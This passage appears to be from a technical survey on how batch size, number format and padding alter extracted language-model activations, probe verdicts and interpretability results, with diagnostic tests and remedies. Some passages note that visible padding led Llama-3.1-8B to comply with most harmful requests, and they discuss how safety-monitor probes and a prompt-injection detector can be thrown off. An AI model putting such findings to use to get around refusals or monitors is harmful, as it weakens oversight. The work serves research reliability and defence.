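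The size of the activation difference doesn't predict which texts will diverge. Du and colleagues compared bf16 and fp16 runs of TinyLlama on 100 problems, and the two runs produced different text within 256 tokens on 59 of them. The absolute L2 distance in the last layer was 1.02 for the texts that diverged and 1.14 for those that agreed. The gap between the two highest logits was 0.04 for the texts that diverged and 5.73 for those that agreed.

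Activation distances become much larger once the two runs are processing different tokens. In bf16, almost every relative distance at the prompt, recorded after the third block, was between 0.001 and 0.03. At token 20, the distance was still below 0.03 for 74% of texts and between about 0.3 and 3 for another 24%. Only 1.5% fell between the two groups. The groups are clearly separated at this early block because its vector depends mainly on the current token.

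Khatri originally classed a text as diverged if this distance exceeded 0.1. Using the recovered tokens instead changed the share of diverged texts by less than one percentage point on average, which confirmed the rule. But the rule detects a difference in the current token, so it can miss a divergence when two runs have different earlier tokens but the same current one.

Measures that pool all the texts mix these two groups. At token 20, the median CKA after a bf16 batch-size change was 0.64, and the overlap of ten nearest neighbours was about 0.45, mostly because the two runs had generated different sentences. In fp32, where the tokens matched, the median relative distance at generated positions was only 7 × 10⁻⁷.

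### How a difference reaches a probe

The simplest probe in the experiment, logistic regression, takes an activation *x* and computes the probability of a label such as "spam":

$$P(\text{spam}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where training determines the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The verdict is "spam" when *w*·*x* + *b* is positive. A rounding difference δ changes this score by *w*·δ, so it can flip the verdict only if the score was already closer to zero than that.

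The vectors (2, 1, 2) and (2.2, 0.9, 1.8) have a relative L2 distance of 0.1. A probe with weights (1, 1, 1) gives them weighted sums of 5 and 4.9. With a bias *b* of −4, the scores are 1 and 0.9, so the probe classifies both vectors the same way. With a bias of −4.95, the scores are 0.05 and −0.05, so it classifies them differently.

Khatri also trained small neural networks with one or three hidden layers of 256 units. Each probe used activations from one model, dataset, depth, position and format, always at batch size 4. With Gemma in fp16 excluded, this gave 768 probes. Each probe learned to recognise either positive reviews or spam. Khatri left out TruthfulQA because it had no suitable labels. Khatri then tested each probe on activations of new texts from every available configuration.

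At the last prompt token, probe accuracy did not change in 74% of the tests under a changed configuration. The largest change was 0.47 percentage points, a net change of five of the 1,066 sentences in the review test set. At generated tokens, the largest change was 2.35 points, or 25 sentences. Gains and losses nearly cancelled, so changing the configuration didn't make the probes consistently worse.

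### Verdicts that flip

Comparing a probe's predictions text by text reveals more changes between runs than comparing its accuracy. This analysis pooled 174 pairs of runs and covered the probes trained on fp32 activations from the last block. The last two columns separate the texts for which both runs had the same token at all four recorded positions from those for which they did not.

| Activation read by the probe | Mean change in accuracy (points) | Flips, all texts | Flips, same tokens | Flips, different tokens |
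|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.04 | 0.076% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Generated token 5 | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| Generated token 10 | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| Generated token 20 | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.9% |

At token 20, about a fifth of the comparisons involved different tokens, and these produced 96% of the flips. The probe's output was slightly more prone to flip on these texts from the start, but that can't account for their flip rate of 12.9%. At the prompt, before the generated text could differ, the same group had a flip rate of only 0.11% (first row of the table).

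The divergent texts weren't harder to classify either. Khatri found an average accuracy gap of at most 0.24 points between texts that had and hadn't diverged, and the gap changed sign between positions. The two runs gave the probe different continuations, which it sometimes classified differently.

Among texts with matching tokens, the flip rate at token 20 was still twice the rate at the prompt. Some of those texts may have diverged between recorded positions and then returned to the same tokens. Accuracy on texts with matching tokens also fell from 94.6% at the prompt to 87.7% at token 20, so more of the scores may lie close to zero, where a small difference between runs can flip them.

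The pooled rates depend on which comparisons are pooled. Changing only the batch size flipped 0.14% of prompt verdicts in bf16 and 0.018% in fp16. At token 20, the rates were 3.6% and 0.63%. In fp32, no verdict flipped in 201,960 comparisons. Whichever setting changed, between 12.5% and 15.8% of verdicts flipped once the tokens differed, so the setting affected the flip rate mainly by changing how many texts diverged.

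Probe verdicts were much more stable than the model's choice of token. Changing the batch size in bf16 flipped 0.14% of verdicts at the prompt but changed 2.1% of the first generated tokens. A probe chooses between two well-separated classes, while the model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens and often has two close candidates.

### Why accuracy hides flips

Suppose a probe judges 1,000 texts. In the second run, 14 correct verdicts become wrong and 13 wrong ones become correct. The probe has changed 27 verdicts, or 2.7%, but its accuracy has fallen by only 0.1 points. With *g* gains and *l* losses among *n* texts, the two measures are

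$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{g + l}{n}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{g - l}{n}$$

The average test set had 935 texts, so a flip rate of 2.76% means about 26 flips. If each flip were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, gains and losses would differ by an average of √(2 × 26/π), or about four texts, which would change accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. The measured average change was 0.31 points, about what random flips would produce.

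Khatri reports that accuracy understates the changes in verdicts by a factor of two to nine, but this factor depends on the size of the test set. With 100 times as many texts, the number of flips would grow a hundredfold, but the typical imbalance between flips that correct errors and flips that introduce them would grow only tenfold. The flip rate would stay the same while the change in accuracy became ten times smaller, so a large test set can make an unstable probe look more stable.

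Measures based on the ranking of texts also changed little. AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, moved by at most 0.05 points on average at any position. This is reassuring for a study that reports how well a layer separates two classes, but less so for a monitor that classifies a single conversation.

Similar accuracy scores can also hide differences in individual answers. In an experiment by Du and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B answered 27% of 100 mathematics problems correctly in bf16 and 28% in fp16, two 16-bit formats. Nine problems were correct only in bf16 and ten only in fp16, so 19% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Only 2% changed for Llama-3.2-3B, which was more accurate and used its normal chat format.

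*Exact on Paper* (2026) makes a similar comparison for shortcuts in serving software. Two 8-bit configurations passed a test that allowed accuracy to change by one point, but failed a test of how many individual answers changed. Restarting the system with the same settings changed 0.74% to 1.83% of graded items. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate between two nominally identical runs. Khatri's fp32 comparisons give a floor of zero for that pipeline, but the floor may be higher on a busy server.

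### Where the measurements may not carry over

Khatri padded every text to 128 tokens, so each text had the same amount of padding in every run. An error in the mask or position ids would also have been the same in every run, and the comparisons could not have revealed it. The small distances therefore do not measure the effect of padding. The design also kept the prompt's matrix shapes within a narrow range. Batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts gave the kernels 512, 1,024 and 2,048 rows, whereas a 20-token text run alone without padding gives them 20.

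Other experiments suggest that ordinary batches, in which text lengths vary, can be less repeatable. *BlockLock* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same request, batched with different texts each time. With Gemma 3 4B split across two GPUs and ordinary padded batches, all pairs of runs agreed at batch size 1, but only 72.4%, 43.6% and 21.8% agreed at batch sizes 2, 4 and 8. Agreement stayed at 100% under two methods that fixed the shape of the batch, which suggests that changes in shape caused the disagreement. These figures compare outputs, so they can't be converted into activation distances.

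The test on Qwen3-4B in *Factorized Context Attention* also used texts of different lengths. Raising the batch size from 1 to 8 changed an answer's score by a median of 0.25, or two bf16 steps, and by at most 1.75. This changed six of 225 answers under one method of choosing an answer and five under another. The first method's rate of 2.7% is close to Khatri's rate for first generated tokens, though the tasks and the range of batch sizes differ.

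The effect of batch size also depends on text length. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, typically used prompts of 10,000 tokens and found that batch size had no effect on prefill results above about 4,000 tokens. With that many rows, the software apparently uses the same kernels at every batch size. Khatri's texts are short enough that the choice of kernel still changes, so the bf16 distances may overstate the effect of batch size on long documents. During generation, by contrast, Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results, but this became rarer as the text grew longer.

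Khatri did not compare attention kernels. In Cankaya's experiments, number format and quantisation had the largest effects, followed by the attention implementation and the GPU model, and then batch size. This ranking seems to conflict with the Gemma result, in which batch size mattered slightly more than the change from fp32 to bf16. The longer prompts may explain part of the disagreement, and Cankaya's format comparisons also included quantised weights.

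Differences in software versions can also change activations, which a single study with fixed versions can't measure. Cankaya found that major updates to the kernel libraries changed hidden states by 1% to 5% of their norm. By that measure, extractions made before and after such an update could differ more than Khatri's bf16 runs at different batch sizes. Different cards of the same GPU model gave bit-identical results, so swapping one for another shouldn't change the activations.

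The perfect agreement in fp32 covers only 20 generated tokens. Yuan and colleagues compared much longer answers across varied hardware, and a few diverged even in fp32. Production servers also use larger, constantly changing batches and may split a model across several GPUs.

The probe tasks were fairly easy. On the prompt, average accuracy was 85% to 87% for reviews and 98% to 99% for spam. Accuracy at generated tokens changed more on the harder task, by an average of 0.36 points for reviews compared with 0.20 for spam. Safety probes may have less room for error than the spam probes. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, for detecting harmful content from Llama-3.1-8B activations. The scores were 99% on one benchmark but only 83% and 84% on two others. Real monitors often use thresholds that allow very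 few false alarms, and Khatri expects this to make them more sensitive to extraction differences.

It is also unclear how the changes compare with ordinary variation in probe training, because each probe was trained with only one seed. Khatri repeated the training with that seed and got exactly the same accuracies, which rules out the training code as a source of the differences. But the largest change at the prompt, 0.47 points, could still be much smaller or much larger than the change a new seed would typically cause.

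No independent group appears to have repeated the probe experiment, so the probe flip rates lack independent evidence. According to Khatri, an August 2026 study with Dun Li Chan, *Do All LLMs Know When They're Being Harmful?*, also found prompt activations largely unaffected by batch size across several model families. This supports the result for prompt activations, but the two studies share an author. The independent evidence is strongest for the size of the bf16 distance and for the divergence of generated text.

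## When does an extraction difference look like a finding?

In Khatri's experiment, changing the batch size in bf16 moved a typical activation by about 1% of its length and almost never changed a probe's prediction. A difference of the same size can produce a false result if it points in the same direction for every text in one group. The relative L2 distance for each text is about 0.01 in either case, so it doesn't show whether the differences share a direction.

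### Independent noise and shared shifts

Many interpretability methods start by subtracting the mean activation of one class of texts from that of another. Suppose each class has *n* texts, and extraction adds an error δᵢ to each activation, with a typical length ε (as a fraction of the activation's length). The expected squared length of one class's average error is

$$E\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i \right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\left(\sum_i E\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} E[\delta_i \cdot \delta_j]\right) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

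The second sum is zero because the dot product of two independent errors with zero mean averages to zero. If the errors in the two classes are also independent of each other, their squared lengths add, and the difference of means has a typical error of ε√(2/*n*). With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 texts per class, this is about 0.00045.

If every text in one class receives the same error vector, also of length 0.01, averaging doesn't shrink it, so the difference of means is off by the full 0.01, about 22 times as much. If every text in both classes receives this vector, the error cancels.

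Texts in a class can also share part of their error. If the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the second sum is no longer zero and the typical error becomes ε√(2(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*). The table shows that even a slight correlation is enough to matter.

| Texts per class | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.01 | Error shared by one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.01 |
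| 1,000 | 0.00045 | 0.0015 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.0014 | 0.01 |

More data can make a shared shift more convincing. Activations vary from text to text, and if they scatter around the class mean by half the length of a typical activation vector, the difference of means has a sampling error of 0.022 at 1,000 texts per class, which is larger than the shift. At 5,000 texts per class the error equals the shift, and beyond that the shift becomes increasingly statistically significant.

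### How well the assumptions hold

The favourable result of 0.00045 assumes that the errors average to zero and are independent from text to text. Khatri tested parts of this assumption. Of the 365 prompt tests in which a probe's accuracy changed, 178 were losses, about half. At token 20, 6,671 verdicts changed from one class to the other, and 6,813 changed in the opposite direction. A shared shift along a probe's direction would have pushed most borderline verdicts the same way. However, both comparisons pool many pairs of runs, so opposite shifts in different pairs could have cancelled. Most of the flips at token 20 also followed a change in the generated text.

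The activations from Khatri's three batch sizes are equally far apart, which rules out a steady drift. Each batch size could still add its own shift to every text, because three shifts of equal length in unrelated directions would also produce equal distances. CKA and the rotation test can't detect this kind of shift because both subtract each run's mean first. The average difference vector over many texts would measure it directly, but Khatri doesn't report that vector.

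Some of the error is probably shared across texts, especially when the number format changes, because rounding always treats the same number the same way. If a coordinate is close to 257.2 in every text, bf16 always stores it as 258, a shift of about 0.8 from fp32. The errors that Qiu and Yao traced in FlashAttention also tended to have the same sign.

### When padding follows text length

For example, a researcher might want to know whether a model represents politeness, using rude messages that average 20 tokens and polite ones that average 40. The script pads every message on the left to 60 tokens but omits the attention mask, so the model attends to about 40 pads before a typical rude message and 20 before a typical polite one. The pads therefore distort the two classes' activations by different amounts, and a probe for politeness can reach high accuracy by detecting the padding. Testing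 the probe on new messages won't reveal the mistake if those messages have the same difference in length.

Himelstein and colleagues gave harmful and harmless prompts equal numbers of visible pads, and the refusal direction still changed. Unequal numbers would add another difference between the classes. Visible pads can also distort conclusions about behaviour. With fewer than 32 of them, Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused harmful requests, but with 128 it complied with 77.5% of them. If a researcher batched short requests with a long document and left the pads visible, the short requests would seem better at getting past the model's refusals, and the researcher might attribute this to their wording.

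Prompt length can also confound a probe's results when the padding is correct. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts from activations whether a model's code will pass its tests. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Removing the linear effect of length from each activation coordinate lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.842, so length explains only a small part of its success.

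This control would also catch some padding errors, but possibly not all of them, because the effect of visible padding isn't linear. As in the earlier softmax example, each additional pad adds less to the pads' total share of attention. Subtracting a straight line from that curve leaves a remainder that a probe could still use.

### When each group has its own run

Suppose a team extracts harmful prompts in bf16 at batch size 16 and adds harmless ones months later in fp32 at batch size 4. Any shift between the runs is then a difference between the groups. A shift of 1% can be enough to separate them completely. If activations have length 100, a 1% shift has length 1. The group means are then ten standard deviations apart if the shift lies in a direction along which texts vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. Cross-validation doesn't detect the problem, because the held-out texts come from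 the same two runs.

A similar confound arises when each group comes from a different dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which represented deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After they subtracted everything that the source dataset, number of answer options and response length could linearly predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance.

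Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation came entirely from the format of the tasks, but their subtraction can't establish this. Every deductive question came from one dataset and every inductive one from another, so removing the average effect of the source also removes the average effect of the reasoning type. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model did represent the types differently. The experiment does show that this design can't separate the two explanations. Extraction runs have the same problem when each group comes from a different run. If the groups differ by 0.04 in some direction, the data are equally compatible with a real difference of 0.03 plus a shift of 0.01 between runs and with a shift of 0.04 alone.

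In a smaller example from Khatri's results, changing the number format moved probe accuracy at generated tokens by an average of 0.38 points when both runs used the same GPU, and by 0.27 points when the GPU changed as well. These averages don't show that switching GPUs makes probes more stable, because every same-GPU comparison involved bf16, the noisier format, while many of the others compared fp32 with fp16. Khatri therefore draws no conclusion about the GPU from the two averages.

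### When a base model and its fine-tuned version run differently

Researchers often compare a model before and after fine-tuning to see which layers changed. In a constructed example, fine-tuning moves activations by 0.3% of their length in an early layer and by 2% in a late one. Both models ran in bf16, but at different batch sizes, which adds a difference of 1.3% in each layer, the size that Khatri measured for Llama. If the fine-tuning and batch-size differences are at right angles, the researcher measures a total difference of √(0.3² + 1.3²) ≈ 1.3% in the early layer and √(2² + 1.3²) ≈ 2.4% in the late one. The late layer seems to have changed less than twice as much as the early one, although fine-tuning changed it nearly seven times as much.

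Averaging the difference vectors over many texts before taking the length would reduce independent noise but wouldn't remove a shared shift, which would then look like a direction that fine-tuning had added. The fine-tuned model may also come with different tokenizer settings, such as another padding side, so the researcher might compare activations from different tokens.

### Readings that small noise can change

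Rounding matters most when a result depends on a small difference. Kasa and colleagues found that changes in execution alone flipped a text classifier's label only where its two leading classes were nearly tied. Changing the padded width altered the position ids in their left-padded GPT-2 classifiers, which flipped labels in about one in five comparisons, including many where the classifier had been confident. An input error can therefore overturn clear results, while independent rounding noise is mainly a risk for the following kinds of reading.

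A text's nearest neighbours, the texts with the closest activations, changed between Khatri's runs, so a claim based on a single nearest neighbour is less reliable than one based on broad clusters.

**Threshold features** come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In one common design, JumpReLU, each feature has a score, which is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. The feature's output equals the score if the score exceeds a threshold and is zero otherwise. As an illustration, suppose the weights have length 1 and rounding changes an activation of length 100, with 4,096 coordinates, by a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The score typically changes by 1/√4096, or about 0.016. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.510 can fall to 0.494, which changes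 the feature's output from 0.510 to 0. How often this happens depends on how many scores lie near the threshold.

**The logit lens** applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.03 at layer 20 and by 2 from layer 24 onwards. A small change in the vectors can remove the lead at layer 20, and the answer may then "first appear" at layer 24.

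**Exact-equality tests** check whether two activations match in every bit. A researcher might use one to test whether later tokens affect earlier ones, by running a text with and without its second half. The two inputs have different shapes, so the computation may round differently, and the test can fail even if the model is causal.

**Small differences between large vectors** are vulnerable to extraction errors because subtraction removes what the vectors share but keeps their errors. If two activations of length 100 truly differ by 2 and each has an independent error of length 1, the difference has an error of about 1.4, or 70% of its true size. Real effects can be this small. In *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, Balogh (2026) changed numbers in sentences, for example "3 doses" to "8 doses", and found that the autoencoder's output for GPT-2 moved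 by 2.1% of its length on average. An extraction error of 1% would be about half that size.

Subtraction may also explain a result from Kasa and colleagues. Switching from fp32 to bf16 changed about 1% of the labels from a GPT-2 classifier that compares the likelihood of the whole text under each class, but none from a BERT classifier that scores the classes directly. The GPT-2 label depends on the difference between two long sums of log-probabilities, and an error that is small relative to either sum can still exceed that difference.

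### Documented cases

A search of arXiv found only five papers that describe an interpretability result affected by this general kind of extraction or analysis error. Two of the five involve padding or masks, and none involves batch size, number format or the choice of attention kernel. Code repositories, forum threads and journal errata may describe more cases, but errors that nobody noticed would not appear in any of these sources.

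The clearest case is in Balogh's paper, where a script captured activations from a pad token in Gemma 2 and the result looked like a property of the model. The script read a fixed index, which held a pad because Gemma's tokenizer pads on the left. For each type of edit, such as negation or a changed number, Balogh measured how evenly the autoencoder responded to different sentence pairs. The measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the responses are equal and approaches 1 when a single pair accounts for nearly all of the response. A new training penalty was meant to lower the coefficient, but in Gemma 2 it appeared to reach a plateau.

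Balogh doesn't say which index the script used. It may have counted the real tokens and subtracted one, which is correct for right padding but would have this effect with left padding. In a row with 11 pads followed by 8 real tokens, that rule gives index 7, which is a pad. Under causal attention, that pad can't attend to the sentence after it, so editing the sentence can't change the pad's vector, and no training penalty could make the autoencoder respond to the edit. Once Balogh used the attention mask to find the last real token, the penalty lowered the coefficient by 0.23 in Gemma 2, close to the 0.29 in GPT-2 and 0.24 in Qwen 2.5. Balogh reports no figures for the faulty version, so the size of the false effect is unknown.

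*Phase Space Attention* (2026) reports correlations from before and after the correction of an analysis error. The model had computed the right attention scores, but the later analysis subtracted one table of scores from another while both still contained minus infinity at the masked positions. Minus infinity minus itself is NaN, which spread through the calculation of a frequency spectrum, and the software recorded the resulting correlation as 0, as if there were no relationship. With the masked entries set to zero and the same trained weights, the correlation was between 0.998 and 0.9994 in all six settings with a nonzero value of the parameter under study.

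*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) lists five software bugs from a study of why language-model agents ask unnecessary questions. The paper says two of them would have led to a false conclusion. In the first, the code that loaded OLMo-3 left an attention weight unfilled, so different prompts produced bit-identical activations at the last position. A check that different prompts give different activations caught the bug. The group had initially excluded OLMo-3, but after the fix it became one of the five model families in the main results. In the second, generation ran past the end of the agent's turn and the next word was joined to its answer. This made the unedited model look worse than it was, and so made every attempt to improve it look more effective.

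A third bug in that study concerned the basis of the captured vectors. Zavattari and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder trained on raw residual streams to activations from a library that had preprocessed the model's weights. Fixing the bug lowered the reconstruction error only from 8.65 to 8.58, because the error measure was unsuitable for such similar prompts. They found the mismatch by reading the code and never measured how it had affected the later analysis.

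*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) uses activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another to see how the output changes. A hook index was misaligned in StableLM-2, so the paper labels that model's patching result an artefact and excludes it from the interpretation. It provides corrected code but no new result for the model.

The remaining case involves faults in another group's published code. Attention Tracker, a method by Hung and colleagues, detects malicious instructions hidden in a text by measuring how much of the last token's attention goes to the user's instruction compared with the other data. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that the code added a beginning-of-sequence token to prompts that already had one. For most of the models they tested, this shifted every later token one place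 to the right, so the code measured attention over the wrong spans. It also counted one token too many in both the instruction and the data. They corrected both faults before running their own experiments. The method performed near chance on realistic agent tasks for most model families, so the faults don't explain that weakness. Kawasaki and Lee didn't compare the old and corrected code on the same data, so the effect of the faults on the originally published scores is unknown.

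## How can the cause be identified and removed?

Most extraction errors produce no error message, so a researcher has to look for them. A few test runs on about twenty texts of different lengths can expose most of the causes described so far. Each test should change only one setting, and the comparison should cover only real tokens.

### Aligning the real tokens

The following pseudocode selects the real tokens of each text and computes the relative L2 distance at each of them.

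```
function real_tokens(acts, ids, mask):
    keep = columns where mask == 1
    return ids[keep], to_fp32(acts[keep])

for each text:
    ids_a, A = real_tokens(run_a[text])
    ids_b, B = real_tokens(run_b[text])
    n = length of the longest common prefix of ids_a and ids_b
    if the text is a prompt:
        require n == len(ids_a) == len(ids_b)
    require all entries of A[:n] and B[:n] to be finite
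    for i in 0 .. n-1:
        distance[text, i] = norm(A[i] - B[i]) / norm(A[i])
```

The function returns the real tokens in the same order whether each run was padded on the left or the right. Converting to fp32 before computing the norm keeps the squares from overflowing. For generated text, the comparison covers only the common prefix, which is the tokens before the runs first differ.

### Seven tests

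| Test | Rounding difference | Input error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the identical run | usually none, so the bits match | usually none, because the mistake repeats too |
| Run a prompt alone and in a batch | small distance for every text | large distance for some texts, often the shorter ones |
| Add pads at batch size one | small changes with no clear trend | a large change that grows with the padding or appears at certain lengths |
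| Print masks and position ids | correct values | a 1 at a pad, a 0 at a real token, or shifted or uneven numbering |
| Switch the attention kernel | small distance from the first attention block onwards | large distance from the first layer that the kernel handles wrongly |
| Compare a cached pass with a full pass | small distance | large distance from the first token that uses the cache |
| Repeat a failed comparison in fp32 | distance shrinks by a factor of thousands | distance stays about the same |

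The repeated run gives the noise floor for all the other tests. If it doesn't match the first run bit for bit, the model may be in training mode, where dropout randomly switches off some of its units. Prefix caching can also change the second run by shortening its prefill.

Comparing a single prompt with an ordinary batch changes both the batch size and the padding. Filling the batch with copies of the same prompt avoids padding, so only the batch size changes. The researcher can then replace the other copies with different prompts of the same length. With the shape fixed, a dense model should return the same bits for the target prompt. If the bits differ, the model may have a capacity-limited mixture-of-experts layer, or the software may compute one quantisation scale for the whole batch.

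The padding test should cover every number of pads from 1 to at least 32, because some faults occur only at particular numbers. Testing only 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pads could miss them.

Printing the inputs takes a minute and finds errors that may not show up in the distances. Each mask row should sum to the number of real tokens, and the position ids of those tokens should run from 0 without gaps. In a rotary model, for example, a uniform shift in position ids shows up only in the ids or in the rotated queries and keys.

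For the kernel test, at least one text should be longer than the model's sliding window, if it has one. For the cache test, the researcher should run the same saved token ids with and without the cache, for example eight tokens in one pass, then five followed by three with the cache. If the model generated freely instead, the two runs could produce different text.

The fp32 test needs two fp32 runs that differ in the same setting as the two bf16 runs did. Comparing an fp32 run with a bf16 run would only measure the effect of changing the format. TF32 should be off, and both fp32 runs should use the same attention kernel, since FlashAttention doesn't support fp32.

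The fp32 test is worth running even when the bf16 results look normal, because rounding can hide a masking error. Suppose rounding contributes a distance of 0.012 and a masking error contributes 0.002 at right angles to it. The total is √(0.012² + 0.002²) = 0.0122, so the masking error barely changes it. In fp32, the rounding part falls to about one millionth, and the 0.002 is easy to see.

### Setting a tolerance

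No single failure threshold suits every extraction. If a test fails when the relative distance exceeds 0.01, a typical Llama-3.1-8B activation in Khatri's bf16 runs would fail after a harmless change of batch size. In fp32, an error about 20,000 times as large as Gemma's ordinary rounding difference would pass the same test. A threshold on the absolute difference is no better, because adjacent bf16 values can differ by more than 4,000 in the largest coordinates of some models.

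The number format gives a first estimate. The table shows Khatri's median distances at the last prompt token divided by the largest relative error a single rounding can cause.

| Format | Largest error from one rounding | Median distance after a batch-size change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 8 |
| fp16 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0013 to 0.0017 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| bf16 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.0049 to 0.013 | 1.3 to 3.3 |

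In these three models, the median distance was at most about eight times the error from a single rounding. A bf16 distance of 0.01 is normal, but a distance of 0.3 at a prompt token needs an explanation. The estimate is rough because it comes from short texts and a few batch sizes.

A measured baseline is more reliable. The researcher runs the model twice on the same texts with the same padding, changes only the batch size, and records the distances between the two sets of activations separately for each hook and format. Separate limits matter because the noise varies with depth. If the largest distance at one hook is 0.02, a limit of 0.04 leaves some room for texts outside the sample.

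The limit should then be tested against a deliberate error. If unmasking a single padding token moves the activations by 0.03, a limit of 0.04 would miss the error, and a limit of 0.025 would leave little room above the baseline. Running the check in fp32 would be better, because the baseline is far lower there. Thinking Machines likewise objects to raising a failing test's tolerance without finding out why it fails.

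Distances for individual texts can't show whether many texts share a small shift, so the researcher should also average the difference vectors. If the average is about as long as a typical individual difference, the activations for nearly all the texts shifted in the same direction.

### A padding fault in Gemma 4

A 2026 *Bug Report* by the user atbolsh describes a fault that most of these tests would miss. atbolsh ran Gemma 4 12B in bf16 with SDPA at batch size one, on a 282-token prompt that combined an image with a short question. They tried 13 amounts of left padding and compared the next-token logits with those of the unpadded prompt. The table gives four of the results.

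| Left pads | Total length | Largest logit change | Mean logit change | Top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 288 | 0.50 | 0.14 | no |
| 7 | 289 | 40.19 | 11.58 | yes |
| 8 | 290 | 0.53 | 0.12 | no |
| 64 | 346 | 0.41 | 0.07 | no |

With 7 pads, the model's most likely next token was a special audio marker, although the prompt contained no audio. None of the other 12 amounts of padding changed any logit by more than about 0.70. For text-only prompts, the largest change was about 0.5 to 0.66 at every length atbolsh tried.

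Rounding can't plausibly explain the jump. The highest logits were near 27, where bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so a change of 40 is more than 300 times that spacing. Rounding also wouldn't produce such a change with 7 pad tokens and then almost none with 8.

The script also ruled out the usual mistakes by padding the token ids, mask and token types together, checking that the padded prompt ended with exactly the original tokens, and computing the position ids from the mask. The same padded prompt failed in a batch of two, so batch size wasn't the cause. Two versions of Transformers gave bit-identical results. The model was therefore computing a different function even though the researcher's inputs were correct.

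At first, atbolsh couldn't tell whether the trigger was the 7 pads or the total length of 289. According to a later update, the fault occurs only when the total padded length is one more than a multiple of 32. This fits the original results, because 289 is 9 × 32 + 1 and no other length in the sweep meets the condition. If the rule is right, the same prompt would also fail with 39 pads, which bring the total length to 321.

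A period of 32 suggests code that works in blocks of 32 columns and mishandles a final block with only one column. atbolsh suspected the part of the attention mask that covers the image, or the placement of the image features. Google reproduced the fault and passed it to an internal team, but the discussion gives no confirmed cause or fix. If the large change disappeared when the failing length was run with eager attention, the SDPA kernel or its mask would be the likely cause.

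One of the report's controls does not rule out a fault at the suspect length of 289 tokens. The longer prompt in the batch of two needed no padding, and its logits changed by only 0.55 from a separate run. But that prompt was 289 tokens long in both runs, so a fault that affected both would have cancelled in the comparison. Adding one pad token to the longer prompt would test for such a fault.

The fault is also easy to overlook in ordinary use. Decoding removed the audio marker, and the remaining text, a list of coloured rectangles instead of the requested sentence, could pass for normal variation. atbolsh measured logits, not activations, but the logits are computed from the final residual stream, so a hook there would have captured wrong vectors. If batch widths were spread evenly, about one batch in 32 would have the suspect length. Padding every batch to a multiple of 32 should avoid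 the fault until a fix is available.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit masks and position ids | errors from missing or wrongly inferred inputs | rounding, faults inside the library | almost none |
| Single prompts without padding | padding errors | rounding that depends on text length | slow, since the GPU has little work per pass |
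| Batches of equal length | padding errors | rounding that depends on batch shape | sorting, and some small batches |
| Fixed shape and kernel | changes in rounding between batches | a constant rounding error, padding errors | computation spent on filler |
| fp32 | nearly all rounding differences | input errors | about twice the memory and time of bf16 |
| LayerCast | nearly all rounding differences | input errors | less memory than fp32, with fp32 computation |
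| Batch-invariant kernels | dependence on batch size | rounding error, effects of hardware and versions | 24% to 112% more time in published tests |
| Re-encoding fixed text | text divergence | rounding, input errors | one more pass |

Every extraction script should use explicit masks and position ids. The choice of other remedies depends on whether the researcher needs accurate activations or only consistent ones. Batch-invariant bf16 kernels produce the same vector at every batch size, but with bf16 rounding error. Using fp32 makes the vector more accurate but leaves very small differences between batch sizes.

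Avoiding padding conflicts with fixing the shape unless all the texts have the same length. Running each prompt alone removes padding, but a 20-token prompt and a 200-token prompt still give the kernels different shapes. If one class of texts is longer, its activations may round differently. Padding both prompts to 256 columns would fix the shape, but 92% of the short row would be padding. Fixing the shape also means adding filler texts to bring the last batch up to the usual size.

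For a dataset of moderate size, fp32 is the simplest remedy for rounding. According to Yuan and colleagues, it takes twice the memory and inference time of bf16. Their LayerCast system reduces memory use by storing weights in 16 bits and converting them to fp32 one layer at a time, just before computing with them. It needed 34% less memory than full fp32. The saving is less than half, probably because the KV cache and other intermediate results stay in fp32.

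Yuan and colleagues tested LayerCast with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two and four A100 GPUs, at batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these six settings, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | bf16 | LayerCast | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 5.44 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 1.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
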